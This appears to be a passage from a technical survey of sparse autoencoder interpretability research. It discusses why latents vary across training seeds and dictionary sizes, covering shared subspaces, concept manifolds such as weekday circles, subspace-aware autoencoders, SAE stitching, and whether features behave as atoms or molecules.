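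Latents that fire on the same tokens, like the two for PLOS ONE, can still affect the output differently, and Lim and colleagues did not test for this. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes reporting how many matched pairs also pass a test of their effects on the output. On the vision model DINOv2, the share that passes rises from layer 6 to layer 11.

A latent's failure to reappear with another seed also doesn't show that it is wrong. In one of Song and colleagues' synthetic tests, SAEs had 160 latents for 80 true features. The dictionaries scored 0.95 against the true features but only 0.77 against each other. Because there were more latents than features, each run learned several good approximations of the same feature, and these approximations differed between runs.

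## Unstable latents and the subspaces they share

Matching latents between two SAEs one at a time can't show whether an unmatched latent is missing from the second SAE or whether that SAE covers the same subspace with different directions.

A two-dimensional example shows why. Three decoder directions 120 degrees apart, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), cover the whole plane, and no point needs more than two of them. Two directions alone would cover only the wedge between them, because activations can't be negative. Rotating all three by 60 degrees gives (0.5, 0.87), (−1, 0) and (0.5, −0.87), which also cover the plane. Each new direction lies halfway between two old ones, so the best cosine similarity between the two sets is 0.5 and no latent has a match at the usual threshold of 0.7.

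Yet both sets cover the same plane. Either set can reconstruct the point (0, 1) with activations of 1.15 and 0.58. The point (1, 0) takes one latent from the first set or two from the second, while (−1, 0) takes two from the first or one from the second. If the data fill the plane evenly, neither set has an advantage, and the starting weights determine which one training finds.

### The region that unstable latents occupy

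Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this kind of ambiguity in their 96 SAEs for GPT-2. They first measured how many dimensions the decoder directions of stable and unstable latents take up. Their measure, the effective rank, uses the singular values $\sigma_k$ of the matrix of directions, which describe how far the directions spread along each of a set of perpendicular axes:

$$\text{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

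Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2. If one is nine times the other, the effective rank is 1.38, because the directions lie mostly along one axis.

The effective rank was about 500 (0.65 of the 768 dimensions) for latents that reappear in at most 5% of runs, about 450 for those that reappear in at most 1%, and about 620 for stable latents. The sets compared were the same size, since a larger set would tend to fill more dimensions.

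Unstable latents also occupy a similar region from run to run. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the axes along which one run's unstable latents spread the most captured the unstable latents of other runs nearly as well. They also trained a simple classifier to recognise unstable latents by their decoder directions, and it did about as well on other runs as on the run it was trained on, with an F1 score of about 0.7. Automatic descriptions suggest that much of this region concerns spelling. Among reasonably accurate descriptions, 39% of those for unstable latents mention a substring, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, compared with 11% for stable latents.

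So unstable latents are not scattered at random. But the subspace they share as a group has 450 to 500 dimensions, more than half of the activation space. Finding such a large subspace again in another run doesn't show that any particular latent shares a small one, like the plane in the example, with particular latents of that run.

### A synthetic plane with 20 features

To test whether a small shared subspace could cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built one into synthetic data. They used 100 features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of them in a single plane. Each input was the sum of eight features of strength 1. TopK SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly. Latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared across runs only about 25% of the time and matched the true features poorly. However, the subspaces these latents spanned were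 much more similar across runs than expected by chance.

This plane has true directions, unlike the evenly filled one, and the data contain enough information to find them. Gerasimov and colleagues selected inputs on which exactly one unstable latent fired, subtracted the contributions of all the other latents, and sorted what was left into 20 clusters. The cluster centres matched the true features much better than the latents did. At least some of the disagreement between runs therefore came from the SAEs, not from ambiguity in the data.

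The procedure is impractical as a fix because it requires knowing how many features the plane contains. Putting the cluster centres into the dictionary and retraining the encoder also failed to improve reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues present the shared plane as one mechanism that can make latents unstable, and acknowledge that it may not explain every unstable latent in a real model.

### Circles and other curves in language models

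The best-known real feature that needs more than one direction is the circle of weekdays, which Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) described in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They grouped the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE by cosine similarity, reconstructed activations with one group of latents at a time, and plotted the results. One group produced a circle with the seven days in order. Others produced circles for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. They also altered the activations of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and showed that these models use such circles to calculate with days and months, for example to find the day two days after Monday.

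An SAE is unlikely to represent a circle with just enough latents to span its plane, because nearly every day on the circle would then need two active latents. The sparsity penalty favours a larger set, in which each latent points towards a different part of the circle.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) study such shapes more generally in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* By a concept manifold they mean a low-dimensional, often curved surface on which a model arranges the values of a concept. In Llama 3.1 8B, temperatures lie along a line, years along a helix and colours on a bowl-shaped surface. Moving an activation along one of these shapes changes the model's answers smoothly. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold:

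| | Number of latents | Which latents fire | Tendency to fire together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Just enough to span the subspace | The same ones everywhere, with changing strengths | Positive |
| Shattering | Many more | A different one on each stretch | Negative |
| Dilution | Many more | Several at each point, in overlapping sets | Mixed |

On synthetic mixtures of 48 manifolds, with four active at a time, TopK SAEs came closest to capture when k was about 4. A lower k led to shattering and a higher k to dilution. All five types of SAE for Llama, with up to 65,536 latents, were in the diluted regime on average. Adding latents kept improving the reconstruction of a manifold well after there were enough to span its subspace. Among the latents for calendar years, some fired on years with a particular final digit, while others responded to the decade. Dilution may be one reason SAEs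 trained from different seeds tend to match less closely as k rises, because redundant latents allow more ways of dividing up the same shape.

Bhalla and colleagues argue that this makes unstable dictionaries unsurprising, since many sets of latents can cover a manifold equally well. When they compared different SAEs, the decoder directions were only weakly aligned, but the activations were strongly aligned on inputs from a single manifold. They conclude that the geometry persists even though the latents don't. As the paper notes, however, any SAE that reconstructs a manifold's points well has to preserve their arrangement, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. The SAEs also differed in type, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the seed.

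#### Grouping the latents afterwards

If a manifold is spread over many latents, a researcher has to find out which ones belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by the similarity of their decoder directions, but this can fail because latents that span a subspace efficiently may be at right angles to one another, and those on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions.

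Bhalla and colleagues therefore look at which latents fire together. They fit an Ising model, from statistical physics, which gives each pair of latents a coupling. The coupling is positive if the two fire together more often than one would predict from their firing rates and the other latents, and negative if they do so less often. A strong coupling of either sign suggests that the two latents belong to the same manifold.

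Five measures were compared on nine latents, three each for colours, weekdays and temperature. Ising couplings and the probability that one latent fires given that another does separated the three groups most clearly, while decoder similarity did not. Applied to a whole SAE without labels, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a manifold that nobody had described before, for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

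The test covered only nine latents, though, and the researchers had already selected them as the best ones for their manifolds. Bhalla and colleagues call recovery after training "possible but unreliable", because latents that respond to a mixture of things blur the pattern of co-firing.

### Why training adds directions inside a subspace

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, give two mathematical reasons why an ordinary SAE would use more directions than a subspace has dimensions. The first applies when the SAE can't activate enough latents. Suppose a feature's vectors have length $t$ and fill a region of a $d$-dimensional subspace, and the SAE can use at most $k < d$ latents to represent it. To keep the error below $\varepsilon$, the number of latents in the dictionary must be at least

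$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k},$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. With one active latent in a plane, the exponent is 1, so halving the error doubles this minimum. In three dimensions the exponent is 2, and halving the error quadruples it. Once $k$ reaches $d$, a dictionary of $d$ latents is enough, provided that activations can be negative.

The second reason applies even when $k$ is large enough, and comes from the L1 penalty. Suppose two perpendicular latents span a plane, and both are active on an input. If the squared error is multiplied by one half, the penalty makes each activation too small by $\lambda$, so the reconstruction falls short by $\lambda$ along both axes. A third latent along the diagonal between them has an overlap of $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda$ with the missing part, so activating it slightly reduces the reconstruction term by $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda$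 per unit of activation and raises the penalty by only $\lambda$. The third latent can stay at zero on inputs where it doesn't help, so adding it lowers the average loss.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove this for every direction in the subspace except the original axes. The same saving favoured a single "blue square" latent over separate latents for "blue" and "square", but here the features combine in a continuous range of proportions.

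Their proof assumes that the data evenly fill a sphere in the subspace and that every input gets its best possible code. On such data, rotating the whole dictionary within the subspace leaves the average loss unchanged. So the loss can't determine which extra directions the SAE learns, and different seeds could easily lead to different ones.

However, the L1 argument doesn't apply to TopK SAEs, which were the least stable in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, while ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were the most stable. This weakens the argument as an explanation of the disagreement in real SAEs. It is better evidence about feature splitting than about seed dependence.

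For TopK, Dalili and Mahdavi rely on an experiment with synthetic features of known dimension. They counted how many latents accounted for 90% of the contribution to a feature's subspace. Reducing L0 from 64 to 32 raised this number from about 32 to 647 for 16-dimensional features but left it near eight for four-dimensional features. The lower L0 also made reconstruction worse, so some of the increase may reflect a poor fit overall.

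### An SAE made of subspaces

Dalili and Mahdavi's alternative, the subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA), divides its latents into groups of fixed size. For each input, it keeps the few groups with the strongest overall activations and sets the rest to zero. Every latent in an active group can take any value, including a negative one. Because the limit is on the number of active groups, using two latents from the same group to represent a point on a circle counts the same as using one. A further penalty encourages groups to use fewer dimensions than their size allows.

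Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, for a single feature that fills a sphere evenly, the best SASA sends almost every input to one group, which spans exactly the feature's subspace. The group's overall effect on its input is also unique, but its individual directions aren't, because rotating the coordinates within the group leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The theorem doesn't cover inputs with several active features.

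On GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi compared a SASA of 4,096 groups, each with six latents, with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs of the same total size. Each input activated twenty groups, or 120 latents, the same number as in the other SAEs. In the first-letter test, all of a letter's main latents were absorbed in 8.7% of cases for the SASA and 21.4% for the best of the other SAEs. They also tested whether the units that detect a family of words, such as weekdays, could be used to tell which member was present. A classifier identified the member with 86% accuracy from one SASA group and 69% accuracy from up to six latents of the best ordinary SAE.

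SASA kept slightly less of GPT-2's predictive performance than the others did, 98.7% compared with at least 99.6%. Its automated interpretability score was also lower, at 83% rather than 86 to 88%, possibly because each group covers several related values and so is harder to fit with one description.

SASA also reduced absorption in families such as weekdays and countries to 24%, compared with 46% for the best ordinary SAE. But the test scored each SASA group as one unit and compared it with single latents, which favors SASA. With groups of two latents instead of six, absorption fell only to 43%.

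An experiment on Mistral 7B provides evidence that the model uses the groups. When the researchers removed the subspace of one month-related group, the probability that the model would name a month where one was expected fell from 86% to 41%, while a random control had no effect.

### Could matches be accidents of a shared subspace?

Shared subspaces could also make latents look more stable than they are. Suppose one run covers a plane with eight directions 45 degrees apart, and a second run covers it with a rotated copy. Whatever the rotation, every latent is within 22.5 degrees of one in the other run, so their cosine similarity is at least 0.92. All eight would count as matched even though their directions within the plane are arbitrary. Latents in crowded parts of a dictionary are the most likely to have a match.

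The firing patterns that Lim and colleagues compared are evidence against this. If two of the eight latents were active at every point of the plane, each latent's second-best match would share at least half of its inputs. In their SAEs, a stable latent's best match fired on the same tokens as the latent, but its second-best match and its nearest neighbour in its own dictionary did not.

Lim and colleagues then counted a latent as stable only if its activations also correlated at 0.5 or above with those of its match in each of the other two runs. Their classifier predicted stability as well as before. This is good evidence that most matches in crowded regions are genuine, and that crowding alone doesn't make a latent's direction arbitrary.

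The result doesn't contradict Gerasimov and colleagues' account, which concerns unstable latents, because Lim and colleagues tested only stable ones. It does make one version less likely. If instability came mainly from many similar latents packed into a small subspace, unstable latents should have close neighbours, but they tend to be the more isolated ones. They could still belong to sparse sets like the three directions 120 degrees apart, which cover a plane without being close to one another.

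### What would make a subspace canonical

If individual directions are arbitrary but the subspaces they span are not, the subspaces might be the canonical units. However, recurring across runs isn't enough to make a subspace canonical, since the whole activation space is also a subspace and is the same in every run. A larger subspace is easier to recover but less informative, so some rule has to determine where one subspace ends and another begins.

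Engels and colleagues propose such a rule. They call a multidimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that vary independently, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude would be reducible if they varied independently, and so would a set of dog breeds in which each breed has its own direction. The circle of weekdays doesn't split in either way, because its two coordinates depend on each other and most days need both.

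Independent subspace analysis, a closely related problem in statistics, divides data into mutually independent groups of coordinates. *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* sketches a proof that only one such division exists if no group can be split further into independent parts. The group sizes don't have to be fixed in advance, so the data determine the number of groups and their boundaries.

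A later theorem by Gutch and Theis, as stated in *Convolution Skew-t Distributions* (2026), also requires that the groups not be normally distributed. A round cloud of normally distributed points splits into independent coordinates along any pair of perpendicular axes, so the data don't single out one division. According to *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information*, the order of the groups remains undetermined, as does a rotation within each group once the data have been rescaled. The three rotated directions in the plane likewise leave the rotation undetermined.

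These results don't carry over directly to language models. They require the groups to be independent, but concepts in text are correlated (a month often occurs next to a year, for example). The results also assume the groups fit into the space without overlapping, which isn't true under superposition.

Real features rarely meet the definition of irreducibility exactly, so Engels and colleagues replace it with two scores that measure how close a feature comes to splitting. The weekday circle looks less reducible than typical groups of latents, but the scores have no natural cutoff.

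For now, researchers set the boundaries between groups themselves. Engels and colleagues' groups depend on a similarity threshold, and Dalili and Mahdavi set the maximum size of a group to six latents for GPT-2 and eight for Mistral. SASA's groups don't correspond one-to-one with concepts. In GPT-2, one group responds to days, months, years and seasons. In Mistral, the researchers found eight groups that respond to the names of months. Training such SAEs with several seeds and group sizes, and comparing the subspaces they learn, would show whether these boundaries come from the model or from the settings.

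## Comparing autoencoders of different sizes and training data

Dictionary size may help determine how an SAE divides features among its latents. When two dictionaries differ in size, at least some latents in the larger one have no one-to-one match in the smaller. These extra latents may represent features that the smaller SAE missed, or they may split features it had already learned.

Two groups have compared SAEs over a wide range of sizes and drawn nearly opposite conclusions. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a canonical set of features. Peng and colleagues, who also varied the training data, conclude that larger SAEs recover more of a fixed set of atoms.

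### Stitching latents into a smaller SAE

In SAE stitching, Leask and colleagues insert a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measure how the reconstruction error changes. If the latent adds information that the smaller SAE lacks, the error should fall. If the smaller SAE already represents that information, the reconstruction includes it twice and the error should rise.

Suppose the activation vector is (3, 2) and the small SAE has a single latent with direction (1, 0), which fires at 3. The reconstruction is (3, 0), with a squared error of 4. Adding a latent with direction (0, 1) that fires at 2 removes the error. Adding a second latent with direction (1, 0) that fires at 3 instead gives (6, 0), and the error rises to 13.

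If $A$ is the set of latents from the small SAE and $B$ the set from the large one, the stitched reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = \alpha\, b_{\text{small}} + (1-\alpha)\, b_{\text{large}} + \sum_{i\in A} f_i(x)\,d_i + \sum_{j\in B} g_j(x)\,e_j, \qquad \alpha = \frac{|A|}{|A|+|B|},$$

where $f_i$ and $g_j$ are activations and $d_i$ and $e_j$ are decoder directions. Each latent keeps its own encoder weights, so it fires on the same inputs as before. The way the formula averages the two decoder biases hardly matters, since the biases of the different SAEs are almost identical.

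Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. They used the same L1 penalty and 300 million training tokens for each.

| Dictionary size | L0 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

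Testing every combination of latents would take too much compute, so they classify each latent in the larger SAE by the highest cosine similarity between its decoder direction and any decoder direction in the smaller SAE. They call the latent novel if this similarity is below 0.7 and a reconstruction latent otherwise. When they added the latents of the 1,536-latent SAE to the 768-latent SAE one at a time, those below 0.7 mostly lowered the error and those above it mostly raised it. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, the 2024 forum post in which Bussmann and Leask introduced the method, describes the threshold as "chosen somewhat arbitrarily".

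By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) are novel. Adding all of them to the smaller SAE lowered its error by almost 10%. One novel latent fires on "make sure", and the closest directions in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller SAE's error exceeds the larger one's by 0.77 where this latent is active, compared with 0.48 where it is inactive.

Reconstruction latents have to replace latents in the smaller SAE, so the researchers link a latent in the smaller SAE to one in the larger SAE whenever their cosine similarity is above the threshold, and then swap each connected group as a unit. If "music" in the smaller SAE were linked to "jazz" and "opera" in the larger one, the swap would remove "music" and insert the other two. But some latents in the larger SAE are linked to several in the smaller one, which ordinary feature splitting doesn't explain,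 and these look more like compositions. A "blue square" latent made of equal parts of perpendicular "blue" and "square" directions would have a cosine similarity of 0.707 with each, just enough to link it to both.

Leask and colleagues turned the 768-latent SAE into the 1,536-latent one in small steps, first adding the novel latents and then swapping the groups. They continued in the same way up to 12,288 latents. Adding novel latents raised L0, and swapping lowered it on average. They report that both stages reduced the error on average, although most swaps raised it when tested individually.

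They repeated the experiment with two public SAEs from the Gemma Scope collection, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Interpolation worked there too, but a cosine similarity of 0.4 best separated helpful from harmful latents. A workshop paper, *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes*, reports the same two categories for GPT-2 and Pythia-410M.

### How new are the novel latents?

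Adding latents to an SAE can reduce its error even if they carry no new information. One reason is that it also raises the number of active latents, which usually improves reconstruction. Another is that the L1 penalty makes activations too weak, so an added latent that points even partly in the right direction can make up some of the shortfall. For a related reason, a commenter on the forum post advised judging error and L0 together.

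The post's "Frankenstein" SAEs show how much this can matter. Bussmann and Leask built them by combining novel latents from SAEs of several sizes and retraining the decoder. One with 40,214 latents reconstructed activations better than the ordinary SAE with 98,304, but L0 rose steeply as they added latents. At 10,485 latents, L0 was already 110, compared with 44 for the ordinary SAE with 12,288. The evidence from "make sure" is more convincing because it comes from comparing two unmodified SAEs whose L0 differs by only about four.

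The cosine shortcut can also mislabel compositions. A latent made of equal parts of three perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each, so the rule would classify it as novel even if the smaller SAE had all three. Measuring the change in error would catch some of these mistakes, because adding the latent would count the same information twice.

A reader of the forum post asked for a comparison of SAEs of the same size, to see how many latents would still look novel. Leask and colleagues later reported that 94% of latents in such a comparison were reconstruction latents. Only about 6% would therefore count as novel without a change in size, so most of the 43% probably reflect the larger dictionary. SAEs that agree less between seeds, such as Paulo and Belrose's Llama SAEs, would need their own baseline.

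### Is any size complete?

Stitching gives good evidence that the smaller SAEs are incomplete, since the larger ones represent things that the smaller ones lack. It can't establish the same for the largest SAE, which has no larger one to compare it with. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size yields a unique and complete dictionary of atomic features. This conclusion also relies on their argument that larger SAEs increasingly learn combinations of features, which they support by decomposing decoder directions. Stitching alone doesn't show whether a dictionary of ten million latents would have a latent for everything that GPT-2 represents at layer 8.

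The errors in the table don't settle the question either. The first doubling of the dictionary reduced the error by 18% and the last by 6%, with no sign of a floor. One would expect this pattern from either a long but finite list of increasingly rare features or an endless supply of combinations, since composition also improves reconstruction at a given L0.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* gives a theoretical reason to expect endless splitting under an L1 penalty. The penalty favours one latent pointing straight at an input over any combination of several. So if dictionary size is unlimited, one optimal solution gives every input its own latent, except that inputs in the same direction from the decoder bias can share one. Such a dictionary would be complete only in the trivial sense that it lists its training data, and its latents would not be atomic.

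Real SAEs are far from this limit. The largest GPT-2 SAE has about one latent for every 3,000 training tokens. The theory also implies that a stronger penalty lets splitting stop earlier, because inputs close enough to the bias don't need a latent. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a network with 64 hidden neurons, trained on a task where the number of meaningful features is known to be limited. As the dictionary grew from half to 16 times the number of neurons, the number of features the SAEs found levelled off with an adequate L1 penalty but kept growing with a weak one. The task had only three problems of four bits each, so the levelling off shows only that endless splitting isn't inevitable at practical sizes.

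### Which latents persist as the dictionary grows

Peng and colleagues checked how many of a small SAE's latents reappear in larger SAEs. Their recovery principle predicts that many should, because an SAE learns the most common atoms first and keeps them as its dictionary gets larger.

The study used two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, which is useful for search. The study trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, doubling from 512 latents to 131,072, on embeddings of about 90 million texts. The value of k was 32 for sizes up to 4,096, 64 for the next three sizes, and 128 for the two largest.

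A latent is persistent if it has a match in every larger SAE. The researchers match latents to each larger SAE separately, using the one-to-one pairing that gives the most pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the 4,096-latent SAEs, 72.6% of latents were persistent for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron.

This result is compatible with the stitching result because the two studies count different things. Leask and colleagues look for latents of the larger SAE that are missing from the smaller one, while Peng and colleagues look for latents of the smaller SAE that remain in the larger one. The 72.6% that persist amount to 2,974 latents, which would make up only 2.3% of a dictionary of 131,072. All of a small SAE's latents could therefore persist in a larger SAE even if nearly all of the larger SAE's latents were novel.

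A latent can also have a matching direction even though it has split. In the "pet" example, a dictionary with one latent for the family would give it the direction (2 pet + cat + dog)/√6, while a dictionary with two would have (pet + cat)/√2 and (pet + dog)/√2. The single latent has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with each of the two, so it would count as matched, although it fires on all pets and they fire only on cats or only on dogs. The researchers therefore also compared activations, which would expose many such cases. Requiring an activation correlation of at least 0.7 lowered persistence to 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron, so most of the matches are not broad latents paired with one of their fragments.

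These figures need a baseline too, since some latents fail to reappear even when only the seed changes. For three sizes of Gemini SAE, Peng and colleagues trained a second copy:

| Dictionary size | Match in the second copy | Match in every larger SAE | Number of larger SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 8 |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 5 |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 2 |

At 32,768 latents, about as many directions disappear when the seed changes as when the dictionary grows, so most of the loss may have little to do with size. By contrast, nearly all latents in the smallest SAEs return with a new seed, but about 40% have no match in at least one larger SAE. Very small dictionaries thus seem to contain many reproducible directions that some larger ones lack.

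Persistent latents also tend to fire often, as the theory predicts. In SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, ranking latents by how often they fire separates persistent latents from the rest with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.92. The relationship is weaker in the smallest SAEs. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) found similar persistence in a transformer trained on chemical data. In an early layer, over 80% of the smaller dictionary's latents matched a latent in the larger one with a cosine similarity above 0.9, although one-to-one matches were less common elsewhere in the model.

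### Changing the training data

If the atoms belong to the model, two SAEs trained on different texts should share the atoms that are common in both texts. To test this, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text. The first contained all the datasets. The next two came from splitting most of those datasets into ones built from Wikipedia and ones that weren't, and the last two came from splitting the same datasets at random.

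Between 26% and 59% of autoencoder directions matched across pairs of collections. The baseline was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. At most 15% of its directions matched, with a median of 1%, so overlap in the texts is not enough to make every method return the same directions.

However, PCA is a weak baseline, because a small change in the data can rotate its components freely among directions with nearly equal variance. The collections also overlap by different amounts, since the full collection includes the texts of all the others and only two of the ten pairs have no datasets in common. In those two pairs, latents that fired often in both collections were much more likely to have a match than latents that were rare in one of them (AUROC 0.84 to 0.93), which supports the theory.

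### Parents and children together

The theory also predicts that a large enough SAE has latents for both a parent feature and its children. Peng and colleagues tested this with three hierarchies: the first one or two letters of English words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species from kingdom down to genus. For each category, they chose the latent and activation threshold that detected it best on half the data, then measured the F1 score on the other half. At every level of each hierarchy, the average F1 score was highest for SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. Larger SAEs also had more parent–child pairs in which separate latents detected the parent and the child.

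A larger dictionary contains more candidates for the best detector, so we would expect some improvement even without a theory of atoms. The geography test also doesn't show that the continent and country latents fire together on the same text, because the researchers used a different question for each. SAEs of every size failed to detect continents reliably until the researchers put each city's name into a question about its continent.

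They also searched for hierarchies without labels, by looking for latents that rarely fire unless a broader latent does. The largest Gemini SAE contained 114,762 such pairs, some of which form chains, such as music to jazz to John Coltrane and food to potatoes to hash browns.

This is hard to reconcile with results from SAEs that use an L1 penalty. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, the best L1 dictionary never contains a latent that fires only while another is active. The paper found no pair that violated its conditions among 3,700 latents in a GPT-2 SAE. Peng and colleagues use a looser definition, under which the child may fire without its parent in up to roughly 30% of cases, so the two counts aren't directly comparable. But the method of enforcing sparsity may also matter. An L1 penalty adds to the loss every time the parent latent fires, while TopK adds nothing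 as long as one of the k places is free. If so, a missing parent latent is not evidence that the model lacks the parent feature.

### Why the latent for "a" disappears and returns

First letters also provide a way to test the prediction that a parent latent lost to splitting returns in a larger dictionary. In the Gemini SAEs, the F1 score for "begins with a" does fall at intermediate dictionary sizes and rise again at larger ones.

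The table shows how often several latents fire on words with four different beginnings. It also lists the directions of these latents as mixtures of latents from the largest SAE.

| Dictionary size | Main parts of the direction | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.91 a + 0.11 as + 0.08 ab | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 0.92 a + 0.10 ah | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048 | 0.85 ab + 0.36 a | 0% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
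| 2,048 | 0.84 ap + 0.34 a | 0% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| 2,048 | 0.79 as + 0.36 a | 3% | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| 131,072 | a | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

An autoencoder with 512 latents has one latent that covers all words beginning with "a". In one with 2,048 latents, narrower latents have absorbed most words beginning with "ab", "ap" or "as". An autoencoder with 131,072 latents again has one latent for all words beginning with "a", along with separate latents for the two-letter beginnings.

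However, the SAEs with 512 and 2,048 latents had k = 32, while the largest had k = 128. When Peng and colleagues trained smaller SAEs with k = 128, the U disappeared. A combined "ab plus a" latent saves one of the k places, which probably matters much less when k is 128 than when it is 32. The parent may therefore have returned because k rose, not because the dictionary grew. The researchers suggest that too small a k may be the main cause of feature splitting.

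The control does not rule out an effect of size, because it skipped several sizes, including 2,048, and would have missed a dip that occurred only around that size. The control also showed that raising k to 128 in the 4,096-latent SAEs lowered the share of persistent directions from 72.6% to 58.7% for Gemini and from 69.4% to 63.6% for Nemotron. Part of this drop may come from a mismatch in k, since three of the five larger SAEs in the comparison still had k = 64.

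### Molecules and compounds

Peng and colleagues call a latent a "molecule" if its direction combines several atoms, and they use this idea to explain how latents change with SAE size. On their account, a small SAE saves latents by merging atoms that often occur together, while an SAE with enough latents and a high enough k represents those atoms separately.

Their main example is a latent in the 4,096-latent Gemini SAE that fires on data transformations, Kafka's *The Metamorphosis*, electrical transformers and whether Autobots are stronger than Decepticons. Using the latents of the largest SAE as stand-ins for atoms, they reconstructed its direction by repeatedly adding the latent that best fitted the remainder. Seventeen latents gave a cosine similarity of 0.975 with the original. The largest contribution came from a latent for the word "transform", followed by latents for the Transformers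 franchise, change in general and electrical transformers. By a rough calculation, 17 latents chosen in the same way from 131,072 random directions would account for little more than a tenth of the direction's squared length, so the close fit isn't due to chance.

Leask and colleagues instead decompose the latents of a large SAE, which they interpret as often being compounds of simpler latents that a smaller SAE already has. They base this on the links between one large-SAE latent and several small-SAE latents, and on a second autoencoder trained on the decoder directions.

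We can't tell from a linear decomposition alone which SAE's directions are the basic units (atoms) and which are combinations of them (molecules). Suppose the small SAE has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the large one has (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Each direction in either set is the sum or difference of the two in the other set, scaled by about 0.71, so either pair could be called the atoms. This symmetry can arise in Peng and colleagues' decompositions because they allow negative coefficients. They also describe the largest SAE's latents as single atoms, but this is true by construction because they chose those latents as the atoms.

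Requiring positive coefficients would rule out this example but not the general problem. In the earlier example of nine coloured shapes, suppose the three colours and three shapes have perpendicular directions. "Blue square" is then exactly an equal mixture of "blue" and "square". But the average of "blue circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle" has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with "blue", so "blue" could also be described as a molecule of three coloured shapes. The second description is less exact, which counts in favour of treating the colours and shapes as the basic units, but real decompositions leave errors whichever set is used to describe the other. A good fit is also easier to find among 131,072 directions than among a few thousand.

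In a real example from the comments on *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, the 768-latent GPT-2 SAE has a single "weekday" latent for all seven days, and the 49,152-latent SAE has one latent for each day. The weekday direction is close to the average of the seven day directions. One could describe the weekday latent as a combination of the seven day latents, or the Monday latent as a combination of "weekday" and whatever distinguishes Monday from the other days.

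Small and large SAEs may both learn latents that mix features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) report in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with fewer latents than there are true features merges correlated features, and does so more severely the smaller it is. This supports reading small-SAE latents as molecules. Large-SAE latents are likely to be compounds when sparsity is tight and there are latents to spare, because using one latent for a combination of features keeps fewer latents active than using one for each feature. Both dictionaries in a pair of SAEs could therefore contain mixtures, with the atoms, if there are any, in neither.

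Peng and colleagues apply the same idea to the SAEs that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. The latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio lie near the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. If these directions are similar because each contains a San Francisco atom, the SAE is too sparse, despite its millions of latents. In Peng and colleagues' own Gemini SAEs, the median cosine similarity between the latents for words beginning with "a" fell from 0.144 at 32,768 latents to 0.008 at 131,072. But k also doubled between those two sizes, so the fall could come from either the added latents or the higher k.

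### What would separate the two readings

The studies differ in so many ways that neither can refute the other.

| | Leask and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Residual stream, one vector per token | Embeddings, one vector per text |
| Sparsity on the main SAEs | L1 penalty | TopK |
| Active latents | 35 to 44, almost constant from 3,072 latents up | 32 to 128, rising with size |
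| Training examples | 300 million tokens | 2 to 4 billion sampled embeddings, with repeats |
| Same-size baseline | 94% of latents match | 55 to 92% of latents match, depending on size |

The most important difference is probably the number of active latents. The largest GPT-2 SAE has 128 times as many latents as the smallest, but activates only about nine more per input. Both groups would expect combinations in this situation. On Peng and colleagues' account, the compounds in the largest SAE would result from too much sparsity rather than too many latents. Their success with embeddings may not carry over, because a vector for a whole text could have a different structure from one for a single token. They name residual streams as the natural next test.

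Training length may also contribute. The embedding SAEs saw several times as many examples, and Lim and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose's finding that SAEs trained for longer agree more across seeds.

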